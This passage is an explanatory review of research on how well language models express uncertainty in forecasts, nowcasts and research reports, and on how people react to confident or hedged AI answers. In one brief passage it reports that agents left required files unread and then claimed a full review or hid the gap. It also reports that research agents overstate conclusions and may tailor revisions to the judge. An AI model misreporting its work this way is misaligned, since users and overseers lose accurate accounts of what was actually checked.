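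Users can improve the ranges a little by specifying the probability they want. When the prompt for an interval didn't include a probability, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Assistants may also leave the probability out of their answers. For example, when asked about Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave only a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Nobody can judge whether such a range is too narrow without knowing how often it should be right.

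Coverage also fell as the correct answers got larger. Most models' ranges contained the correct answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to models judging scale poorly, although large quantities may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

A record of a model's past misses can help correct the width of its ranges. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models estimation questions, whose answers already exist but few people know exactly. The models' 99% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time. The researchers then used conformal prediction, which measures how far the true answers to earlier questions fell outside the models' ranges and widens new ranges to match. Coverage rose to 99%, and the interval score improved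 by 54%.

The heat-pump firm could do something similar. If its 80% intervals have contained only half of the outcomes and the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals need to be about 1.9 times as wide, so a forecast of 40–60 million would become roughly 31–69 million. Ten past forecasts give only a rough estimate of that factor, and it will be too small if next year is more turbulent than the years on record.

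Asking a model to play many different executives can produce a narrower range of forecasts than real executives would give. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 imitate the finance chiefs behind 6,075 survey responses and predict how optimistic each had said they were about the US economy. The imitated answers were spread only about 75% as widely as the real ones. The figure was 90% for executives whose earlier answers GPT-5.4 had seen and 26% for first-time respondents. A simulated panel on a new market, with no earlier answers to draw on, would therefore probably show far too much agreement. The researchers did not test whether the executives themselves were right.

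### Economic statistics before their release

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nowcasts, which are estimates of a statistic for the current or latest period before the official figure comes out. The nowcasts covered 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, unemployment, retail sales and housing starts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models searched the web and gave new estimates every hour for figures released between December 2025 and May 2026. The main human benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of the professional economists Bloomberg surveys in the week before each release.

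GPT-5 tied with the economists, scoring +0.004 on a scale where zero matches the consensus. The other three models scored somewhat lower. The score measures accuracy indirectly. It converts the gap between the model's estimate and the consensus into a predicted move in US stock futures, then compares that with the actual move in the 35 minutes around the release. This gives more weight to statistics that matter to investors, but share prices also move for other reasons, so a perfect estimate would not earn a perfect score. Each monthly indicator also had only about five releases, and hourly estimates add forecasts but no new outcomes, so the results can't show whether GPT-5 or the economists forecast better.

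The models did better than the economists on production and housing but worse on inflation and consumer spending. Two inflation measures and retail sales accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall, so the consensus is still the better starting point for an inflation forecast.

A follow-up in July and August 2026 shows how a point forecast can be overconfident. If the official figure differs from the consensus by *s* and the model's estimate differs from it by *a*, the model has the smaller squared error when

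$$(s-a)^2 < s^2$$

A model's forecast is more accurate than the consensus only if it departs from the consensus in the right direction and by less than twice the actual surprise, which is the gap between the consensus and the outcome. Measured in units of each indicator's usual surprise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone departed by 0.97 on average, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62. It got the direction right 38% of the time and scored −0.080. A team of agents running on the same model, including one that independently checked the work, departed by 0.26, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored +0.020.

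The main results score only single figures, so they don't measure how well the models judged their own uncertainty. A second test used each model's estimate to place a one-dollar bet every hour at prediction-market prices, but the stake was the same regardless of the model's confidence. GPT-5 may match economists' central estimates and still give ranges as narrow as those in *QuantSightBench*.

### When the model remembers the answer

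Zhao and colleagues used unreleased figures because a model may have memorised older ones. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5% and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to then and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. There were only a handful of these quarters, so 40% is consistent with guessing, but it is clearly lower than 98%.

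Memorisation distorts tests of certainty as well as tests of accuracy. A model that has memorised a 2015 share price can give a very narrow range that contains it. Tests on past years would then make the model look skilful and its narrow ranges look justified, but those ranges could fail badly in the first year outside its training data.

Removing names and dates doesn't reliably solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's investor call with placeholders in place of the names, numbers, places and dates. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

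Poor results on past data are ambiguous too, because a model told to ignore later events may be imitating a worse forecaster. This affects the stock-return study, which tested GPT-4o's 80% intervals on returns from before 2024. Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking contests with returns from March to November 2024, after the model's training, and found the same trend-following, but they did not retest the intervals. Graham and colleagues' result is more hopeful, though it covers only one quarter. When they told GPT-5.4 to use no information from after 14 February 2020, its forecasts showed no sign of the pandemic.

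### Picking the better venture

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided the problem by using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and judged which of two projects would raise more. Each model compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and each project's number of wins determined its place in that model's ranking.

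Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best of three investors with business-school training got 67% right, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 managers got 56%, which is not clearly better than chance. Gemini's rank correlation was 0.74, and the best investor's was 0.45. With only 30 projects, luck could explain that difference (p = 0.063), but the gap between Gemini and the managers was clear. Several models also did well in a second round with 26 other projects.

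These results show that some models can tell stronger ventures from weaker ones, but not that they can estimate any venture's odds. Suppose three ventures have a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of repaying their investors, and a forecaster puts them at 90%, 80% and 70%. The ranking is perfect, but an investor who needs at least an even chance would fund all three when they should fund none. The tournament could not have detected this error, because the models were asked only to choose between A and B, not to give a probability.

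Comparisons also leave out the option of doing nothing. A model might correctly rank one country above another for the heat-pump plant even though the plant would lose money in both.

The effect of a ranking error also depends on where in the ranking it falls. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, and most of the money went to a few of them. The best investor ranked the projects better overall than the managers did, but the investor's top five raised only 50% as much as the best possible five, while the managers' top five raised 85% as much.

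### Certainty that the answer leaves out

A model's internal probabilities can show which of its stock predictions deserve more trust. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 news items was positive or negative for a company's share price. They measured its certainty from the token probabilities of the two words and called this measure inner confidence. It is lowest when the two answers are equally probable and highest when one has all the probability.

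The researchers checked the answers against the share price on the same day. GPT-4o was correct about 64.7% of the time in the fifth of cases where its internal confidence was highest, and 51% of the time in the fifth where it was lowest. A reader who saw only "positive" or "negative" could not have told the high-confidence answers from the low-confidence ones.

They then simulated a trading strategy that bought stocks after good overnight news and bet against stocks after bad news. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the return above a risk-free investment, divided by how much that return varies.

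| Predictions used | Average excess return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 50% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −10% | −0.39 |

The loss in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The strategy worked best in small, thinly traded stocks, where trading costs would probably take up more of the profit.

Asking GPT-4o for its confidence did not work as well. Trading only on predictions with high stated confidence returned no more than trading on all of them, and the Sharpe ratio was significantly lower. Chen and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's stated confidence in its stock rankings, which averaged 0.73, did not help improve their accuracy. One reason may be that the model generates its stated confidence after its answer. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza ran the same news items repeatedly, GPT-4o's answers sometimes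 varied between "positive" and "negative", and its stated confidence was on average 0.034 higher after "positive".

A model's token probabilities can help rank its predictions, but a memo can't quote them as the chance that a prediction is right. Even the fifth of answers with the highest token probabilities were wrong more than a third of the time. A company whose software has access to these probabilities could use them to decide which predictions an analyst should check first. It would need to ask the model for one-word answers so that the probability isn't split among synonyms.

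High inner confidence can also be a sign that a model has memorised the answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to recall past stock returns with no other information, it was more confident when its answer was correct. They therefore compared its inner confidence on news from the year before its training data ended with its confidence on news from the year after. Recall would have made it more confident about the earlier year, but they found no significant difference.

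## Whether written reports separate firm findings from speculation

Unlike a one-word stock prediction, a research report has room to express degrees of certainty. An AI research assistant asked about a factory abroad may return several thousand words with dozens of citations. Auditors can check this text against its sources, but not against the model's own certainty.

### Facts and judgments in investment memos

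A search of research preprints found no direct audit of how well AI-written strategy, economic or policy memos separate findings from guesses, though such audits may exist elsewhere. Two studies of policy writing come close. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tests how well models turn scientific papers into policy briefs. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), experts reviewed AI and human recommendations on Chinese social security without knowing which were which, but they wrote open-ended critiques rather than rating certainty.

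The study closest to this question is *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which four AI agents wrote 1,440 investment memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash, and could use only each company's official documents for the quarter. An automated checker then compared 77,272 claims with the same documents. The documents contradicted 1.2–1.8% of each agent's claims, but 37–41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

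Small error rates add up in a long text. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that a memo contains an error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

GPT-5.5's memos averaged 63 claims, with an error rate of 1.77% per claim. If errors occurred independently, about 68% of memos would contain at least one. The actual share was 37% because errors clustered, with three on average in each affected memo.

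A third of GPT-5.5's errors were false statements that a company had not disclosed something. In a memo on Home Depot, it repeatedly listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. In the heat-pump firm's case, "nothing on record shows how the rival reacts" is also a factual claim, so someone should check it before the firm treats the rival's response as pure speculation.

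The audit reveals little about outlooks. The checker did not score judgments, such as an overall "constructive" view of a company. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found that they presented events from after the quarter as established facts. The checker could miss such claims because nothing in the quarter's documents contradicted them. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions, but the paper leaves blank the results for claims marked "verified", so the number of missed errors is unknown.

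### Tone, balance and citations

A report can be cautiously worded and still one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public AI search and research tools in August 2025, before their makers released the current models. Of the 303 questions, 168 concerned debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The researchers called an answer one-sided if it didn't include statements for both sides, and overconfident if its wording also got the top score on a five-point confidence scale. Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper gave one-sided answers to 95% of the debated questions, but none of those answers used the most confident wording. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 55% of the debated questions and overconfident answers to 15%.

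The wording of a question can bias the answer. When the researchers asked GPT-5's research mode about the same debate from opposite directions, it took the side that each question implied. A firm that asks why a country is a good place for its plant should therefore ask, in a separate conversation, why that country is a bad place for it. Asking for advice may also weaken caveats. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that models became less careful about cause and effect when giving practical advice, though it covered only a limited domain, one language and one model family.

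Citations were unreliable too. The share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures are approximate because the AI judge agreed only moderately with people about what counted as support. The researchers also couldn't retrieve about 15% of the linked pages, so a few statements may have had support that the audit missed.

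Readers can also easily attribute an uncited prediction to a source cited in an earlier sentence. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that cites a source for solar cells with over 45% efficiency in laboratories, then says without a citation that the improvement will reduce the land needed for solar farms. The paper's checker traces uncited claims back to the earlier citation and tests whether that source supports them.

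### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Checking statements one at a time can miss a misleading conclusion. Suppose a report cites one study in which subsidies raised heat pump sales and two in which they had no effect. The conclusion "Subsidies raise heat pump sales" has a supporting source, but it doesn't reflect the evidence as a whole.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines smoothing as stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited sources support, when some of them support part of it. The paper's measure, SmoothScore, uses language models to compare a report's main conclusions with everything in the documents it cites.

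One of their examples is a forecast about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. An AI-written report concluded that this method would "become a mainstream component" of training models to reason, especially when a program can check the answers.

The first step is to extract the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, including any hedges and conditions. One agent then searches every cited document for evidence that supports a conclusion, while another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it. For the forecast, they found 61 passages that supported its conclusions and 77 that contradicted or limited them.

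Those counts don't settle the matter, because poor results in creative writing don't cancel out better results in mathematics. The pipeline therefore groups passages by topic, such as how well the method works, how reliable the automatic checks are and how much training costs. Finally, GPT-5 reads the grouped evidence and decides how much the conclusion would have to change to represent it fairly:

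| Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or degree of certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The forecast scored 2. GPT-5 judged that it largely held but needed a caveat limiting it to tasks with answers that a program can check. Someone scoring forecasts would object instead that it gives no date, probability or definition of "mainstream". According to one of the cited documents, the method had already become dominant. SmoothScore does not test whether anyone could check a forecast.

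### Rewriting a smoothed claim

Another conclusion in the study, about federated distillation, scored 5. Federated distillation is a way for institutions such as hospitals to train AI models together without pooling their records. An AI agent wrote that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of institutions having very different data, while "strictly preserving" privacy.

The sources were more cautious. They showed that the method can reduce the problem and the amount of data that institutions share directly. But performance still fell as the differences between institutions grew, and attackers could still extract private information. A version that matches this evidence would be:

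> Federated distillation limits direct data sharing and can reduce the problems caused by differences between institutions' data. Performance still falls as those differences grow, and privacy attacks remain possible.

The benefit is still there, but a hospital that reads this version has a reason to test the system's security before using it.

Agents also tended to turn a result from one setting into a general rule, or to combine separate findings into a conclusion that nobody had tested. For example, one study might find that subsidies increase heat pump sales and another that cheap loans do. These findings would not show that offering both increases sales by the sum of the two effects. Companies often ask which of two options is more promising, and such questions seemed to make smoothing worse because agents dropped qualifications to justify their choice.

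### How common smoothing is

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions that required combining many sources. They took 65 questions from ResearcherBench, 25 from ScholarQA-CS2, 18 from DeepResearch Bench II and 17 from ResearchRubrics. In the table, each range runs from the system's best dataset to its worst.

| System | Materially smoothed claims (score 3–5) | Severely smoothed claims (score 4–5) |
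|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

No system had a rate below 22% on any dataset. On ResearcherBench, reports averaged six or seven main conclusions. In a typical report from Sol, about two of these lacked an important qualification, compared with about six in a typical report from Gemini Deep Research (April 2026 preview).

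Gemini's reports were also the longest and cited the most documents on nearly every dataset. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but among reports by the same system, the number of documents cited was almost unrelated to smoothing. Asking an assistant for fewer sources is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the exact percentages. Two of the researchers independently scored 73 claims and gave the same score 58% of the time. GPT-5 matched one researcher's scores 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time. But that researcher agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's decisions to label a claim materially smoothed. The researcher's average scores also showed a smaller gap between systems, at 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, compared with 1.71 and 3.04 from GPT-5. Two other AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet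 4.5, ranked the systems in the same order but scored them all more harshly.

SmoothScore checks for overstatement, so it does little to discourage excessive caution. A report that concluded only that "results may vary" could get a perfect score and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

### Full documents and better instructions

Agents may leave out qualifications because they never read them. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%, although its search tool may have shown it more text than the researchers could see. Opening documents isn't enough, however. QUEST visited 74% of the documents it cited but saw only extracts that another model had selected to suit its search goal. More than half of its claims were still materially smoothed.

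To test whether better access to sources helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. In some versions, the agents received the full text of the documents they had cited. In some, they also received instructions to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining findings into stronger conclusions, and admit when the sources didn't support a conclusion.

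| What the agent had | Luna: materially smoothed claims | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, but together they more than halved the rate. In one report, Luna had written that one method of training models to reason appeared stronger than another on broad benchmarks, a claim that scored 4. With the full documents, Luna wrote a version that scored 1. It still reported the higher benchmark scores but added that the two studies had run their tests differently, so the comparison didn't prove that either method was better.

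Some of the improvement may come from agents tailoring their reports to the judge, because the instructions closely resemble the judge's criteria. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the agents the evidence that SmoothScore had collected and asked them to revise their reports. On a quality scale based on experts' criteria, Luna gained 4.4 points and Sonnet 5 gained 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without new material. The evidence seems useful beyond SmoothScore, although the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which gave them more chances to meet the criteria.

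The heat-pump firm can copy the most successful setup by attaching the full trade agreement, party statements and central bank projections, with similar instructions. It shouldn't rely on the assistant's claim to have read them all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs were misleading because the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

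### A confidence level for every claim

Another approach is to print a confidence level beside each claim. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a research agent that does this. The agent divides a topic into sections and smaller questions, then repeatedly reasons, searches and reads. After most steps, it updates a score for how well the evidence so far supports its current answer. The finished report includes these scores, which express confidence in the estimate rather than likelihood. Scores above 6 count as high confidence and scores below 4 as low.

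Yuan and colleagues tested the calibration of these numbers only on a question-answering benchmark, where they measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their agent scored 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.36 and GPT-4o at 0.39, with 0 being perfect. They scored full reports for quality but did not check whether the confidence levels in them were right. They write in the abstract that the method significantly increases user trust, but they report no study with users.

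The one annotated report that Yuan and colleagues present, on the philosophies of three famous investors, gives reasons to doubt the confidence scores. While researching Duan Yongping, the agent found a headline listing his three investment principles and gave its answer a confidence of 3. It then opened the page, which contained only the same headline, and raised its confidence to 8. Yuan and colleagues also describe Warren Buffett's preference for companies with lasting competitive advantages as a high-confidence claim, but its score in the report is 5, and the Coca-Cola investment that illustrates it has a score of 3. A reader who used these scores to decide what to check could waste time on well-known facts.

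*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding confidence scores after an answer is written. One model splits the answer into claims of no more than 15 words, another checks each claim, and a statistical correction adjusts the resulting scores using past results. Low scores can prompt a further search or a human review. Splitting an answer into short claims could separate a conclusion from its conditions. SmoothScore is designed to avoid this by keeping whole passages together.

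Readers also can't tell from a number what is wrong with the evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict one another.

### Well-sourced forecasts that are wrong

Nearly all of this work tests whether a report represents its sources fairly, but the sources may be a poor guide to the future. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report can cite its sources accurately even when they are an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. SmoothScore wouldn't detect this, because it examines only the documents the report cites.

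Suppose an assistant finds five outlooks from exporters' associations that all put the chance of ratification at about 90%. A report that repeats this figure matches its sources and could score a perfect 1 for smoothing. If the true chance is 55%, however, its expected Brier score is 0.55 × 0.45 + (0.90 − 0.55)² = 0.37, which is worse than the score of about 0.25 expected from either an accurate forecast or answering 50% without reading anything.

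SmoothScore would penalise an unhedged prediction of ratification based on one minister's remark, even if the prediction came true. Anyone grading the assistant would need to check both the evidence for a prediction and its outcome.

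## How people respond to confident and hedged AI predictions

Readers can make a bad decision by trusting a forecast too much or too little, even if it is accurate, clearly worded and true to its sources. Researchers study this by giving people AI answers in different wordings and recording what they believe or do next. Most of these experiments use exam or trivia questions, which researchers can mark immediately. Only a few use forecasts, and the results of those few seem to conflict.

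### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate from the text alone the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the model's own certainty from its token probabilities but did not show it to participants.

The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers' impressions did. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, GPT-3.5 was more certain of the right one 75% of the time, compared with 59% for readers of its explanations and 50% for guessing. The results for PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini were similar, so the explanations left out most of the useful information in the models' probabilities.

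The readers overestimated how often the models were right, but this result is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right. Readers used to more accurate answers could reasonably have expected a higher score. That doesn't explain why they had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the explanation expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the explanation's length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Across the three models, readers were most confident after the long explanations, but they told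 right from wrong answers no better (54%) than when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty (57%). Nobody has shown that confidence keeps rising up to the several thousand words of an AI research report, but a report's length shouldn't count as evidence that it is well supported.

Explanations can also make people rely more on AI answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports this effect in an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent, so people can catch mistakes when the text gives them clues.

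Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matched the model's certainty. They kept only the cases in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to depend on one.

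Matched wording also did not lead to more correct decisions. When participants answered the exam questions themselves, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one, but the heat-pump firm is better placed than the participants because it can respond to a doubtful forecast of ratification by phoning a trade lawyer or waiting for the party meetings.

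### From "not sure" to "sure"

People often have to make a yes-or-no decision based on a statement that expresses a degree of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an AI's answer in a simulated trivia game, depending on how the answer began.

| How the answer began | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
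| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance. More troublingly, people relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", although the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below 50%. If a memo calls ratification "the most likely outcome" when its probability is 55%, readers could act as if it were settled.

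Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people tend to rely more on plain answers, which express no degree of certainty, than on emphatically confident ones. A plain forecast such as "Parliament will ratify the agreement" may therefore be the most persuasive wording, and assistants use it by default.

### The same hedge in another language

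Rathi and colleagues tested whether people respond to expressions of certainty the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Each person did this 30 times in each language.

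In a separate test, the researchers told models to say how certain they were when answering exam questions and counted how often the confidently worded answers were wrong.

| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
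| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate "overreliance risk", the chance that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The risk is 7% for GPT-4o in English, 12% for GPT-4o in Japanese, and 55% for the small Llama model in Japanese. But nobody in the experiment relied on these wrong answers. The rates come from different questions, and multiplying them assumes that people would trust right and wrong answers equally often once they saw them in full.

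The product is also positive for any model that makes mistakes, so it doesn't by itself show that people trust the answers too much. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, and people relied on such wording 66% of the time, which looks more like caution. Only 30% of the Llama model's strongly worded Japanese answers were right, so relying on them 79% of the time would clearly be too much.

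The Japanese results also show that more hedging doesn't always make people more cautious. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones, roughly matching how people write in each language. Yet the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they treated hedges as ordinary politeness. A faithful translation of a firm's forecast could therefore fail to convey its uncertainty. Including the numerical probability avoids some of that risk, since numbers helped readers interpret climate reports more similarly across languages.

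### When a hedge helps

A hedge helps readers only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Otherwise it lowers reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which hedges were no more common on wrong answers. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, so the results are weak evidence about today's products, but the design isolates the effect of the hedging language.

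The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Some saw no AI answers. The others saw AI answers that were right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half the AI answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

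| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

Only the first-person hedges significantly changed agreement and accuracy, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise language matters. The evidence for that is weaker than this result suggests, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The drop in agreement from unhedged to hedged answers was also larger in the impersonal group (84.7% to 70.9%) than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%).

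Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate because this AI was right only half the time, while people who did their own research were right 74% of the time. Almost anything that made people trust the AI less would therefore have helped. The first-person group did about equally well on hedged answers (75.7% correct) and unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made people warier of the AI overall.

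The same hedges would do harm if the AI were better. If a random hedge makes people switch from the AI's answer to their own research in a share *d* of cases, their accuracy changes by

$$d \times (h - a)$$

where *h* is the accuracy of their own research and *a* is the AI's. With *h* = 74% and *a* = 50%, switching in 10% of cases adds 2.4 percentage points. If the AI were right 90% of the time, it would cost 1.6 points.

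Informative hedges are different. Imagine an AI that gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a reader who checks every hedged answer and gets 60% of those right:

| Where the AI hedges | Reader's correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80 |
| On half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones | 70 |
| On 8 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones | 86 |

The last figure is somewhat optimistic, because questions the AI gets wrong are often hard for the reader too. Nobody knows in advance which forecasts will be wrong, so the equivalent requirement for forecasts is that hedged ones turn out wrong more often than unhedged ones. An assistant that adds "but the situation remains uncertain" to every paragraph doesn't meet this requirement, because it hedges every forecast equally.

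Real conversations offer some evidence that people react to hedges. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. When users responded to a claim they could check, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. They did both more often after an answer that expressed uncertainty, and leaned slightly towards asking for evidence rather than disputing. The hedges may not have caused this, since assistants probably hedge more on difficult questions, where users would query the answer anyway. The records also leave out any checking that users did elsewhere.

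Checking an answer isn't always easy. About 32% of the answers that users responded to in this way referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. A few had other kinds of link.

### Executives and Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker, which had risen sharply. Each participant privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

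*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), a news article on the experiment, reports that the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts proved more accurate.

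This is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes people worse at forecasting, because all three hundred people predicted the price of the same stock for the same day, so there was only one outcome. The groups started from similar averages, and the midpoint between their revised averages was about $1.46 above the start. If Nvidia had closed above that midpoint, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer. The stock often moves by more than $1.46 in a day.

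The finding on confidence is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the price ended up. More executives gave forecasts with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $142, after consulting ChatGPT, while fewer did after talking to peers. The researchers treated the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but someone can copy $142.37 from a chatbot without feeling sure of it. Asking each executive for an 80% prediction interval would have measured overconfidence more directly.

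The researchers suggest several reasons for the optimism. ChatGPT may have extended the rising trend, as GPT-4o did in the tests on stock returns, and the version they used had no live market data. Its detailed, confident answers may have impressed the executives. Colleagues may also restrain one another because they don't want to look naive. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers' advice to consult an AI first and then debate the answer with colleagues seems sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

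### An overconfident assistant that helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that AI assistants made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was designed to be overconfident. In November 2023, the study's 991 participants, recruited online, forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power).

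Two groups had GPT-4 Turbo assistants. One assistant had instructions to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates (how often similar events had happened) and give uncertainty intervals. The other had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions to give no forecasts. The table shows the average error, in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

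| Assistant | Error on all six questions | Error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecaster prompt | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident prompt | 0.64 | 0.47 |

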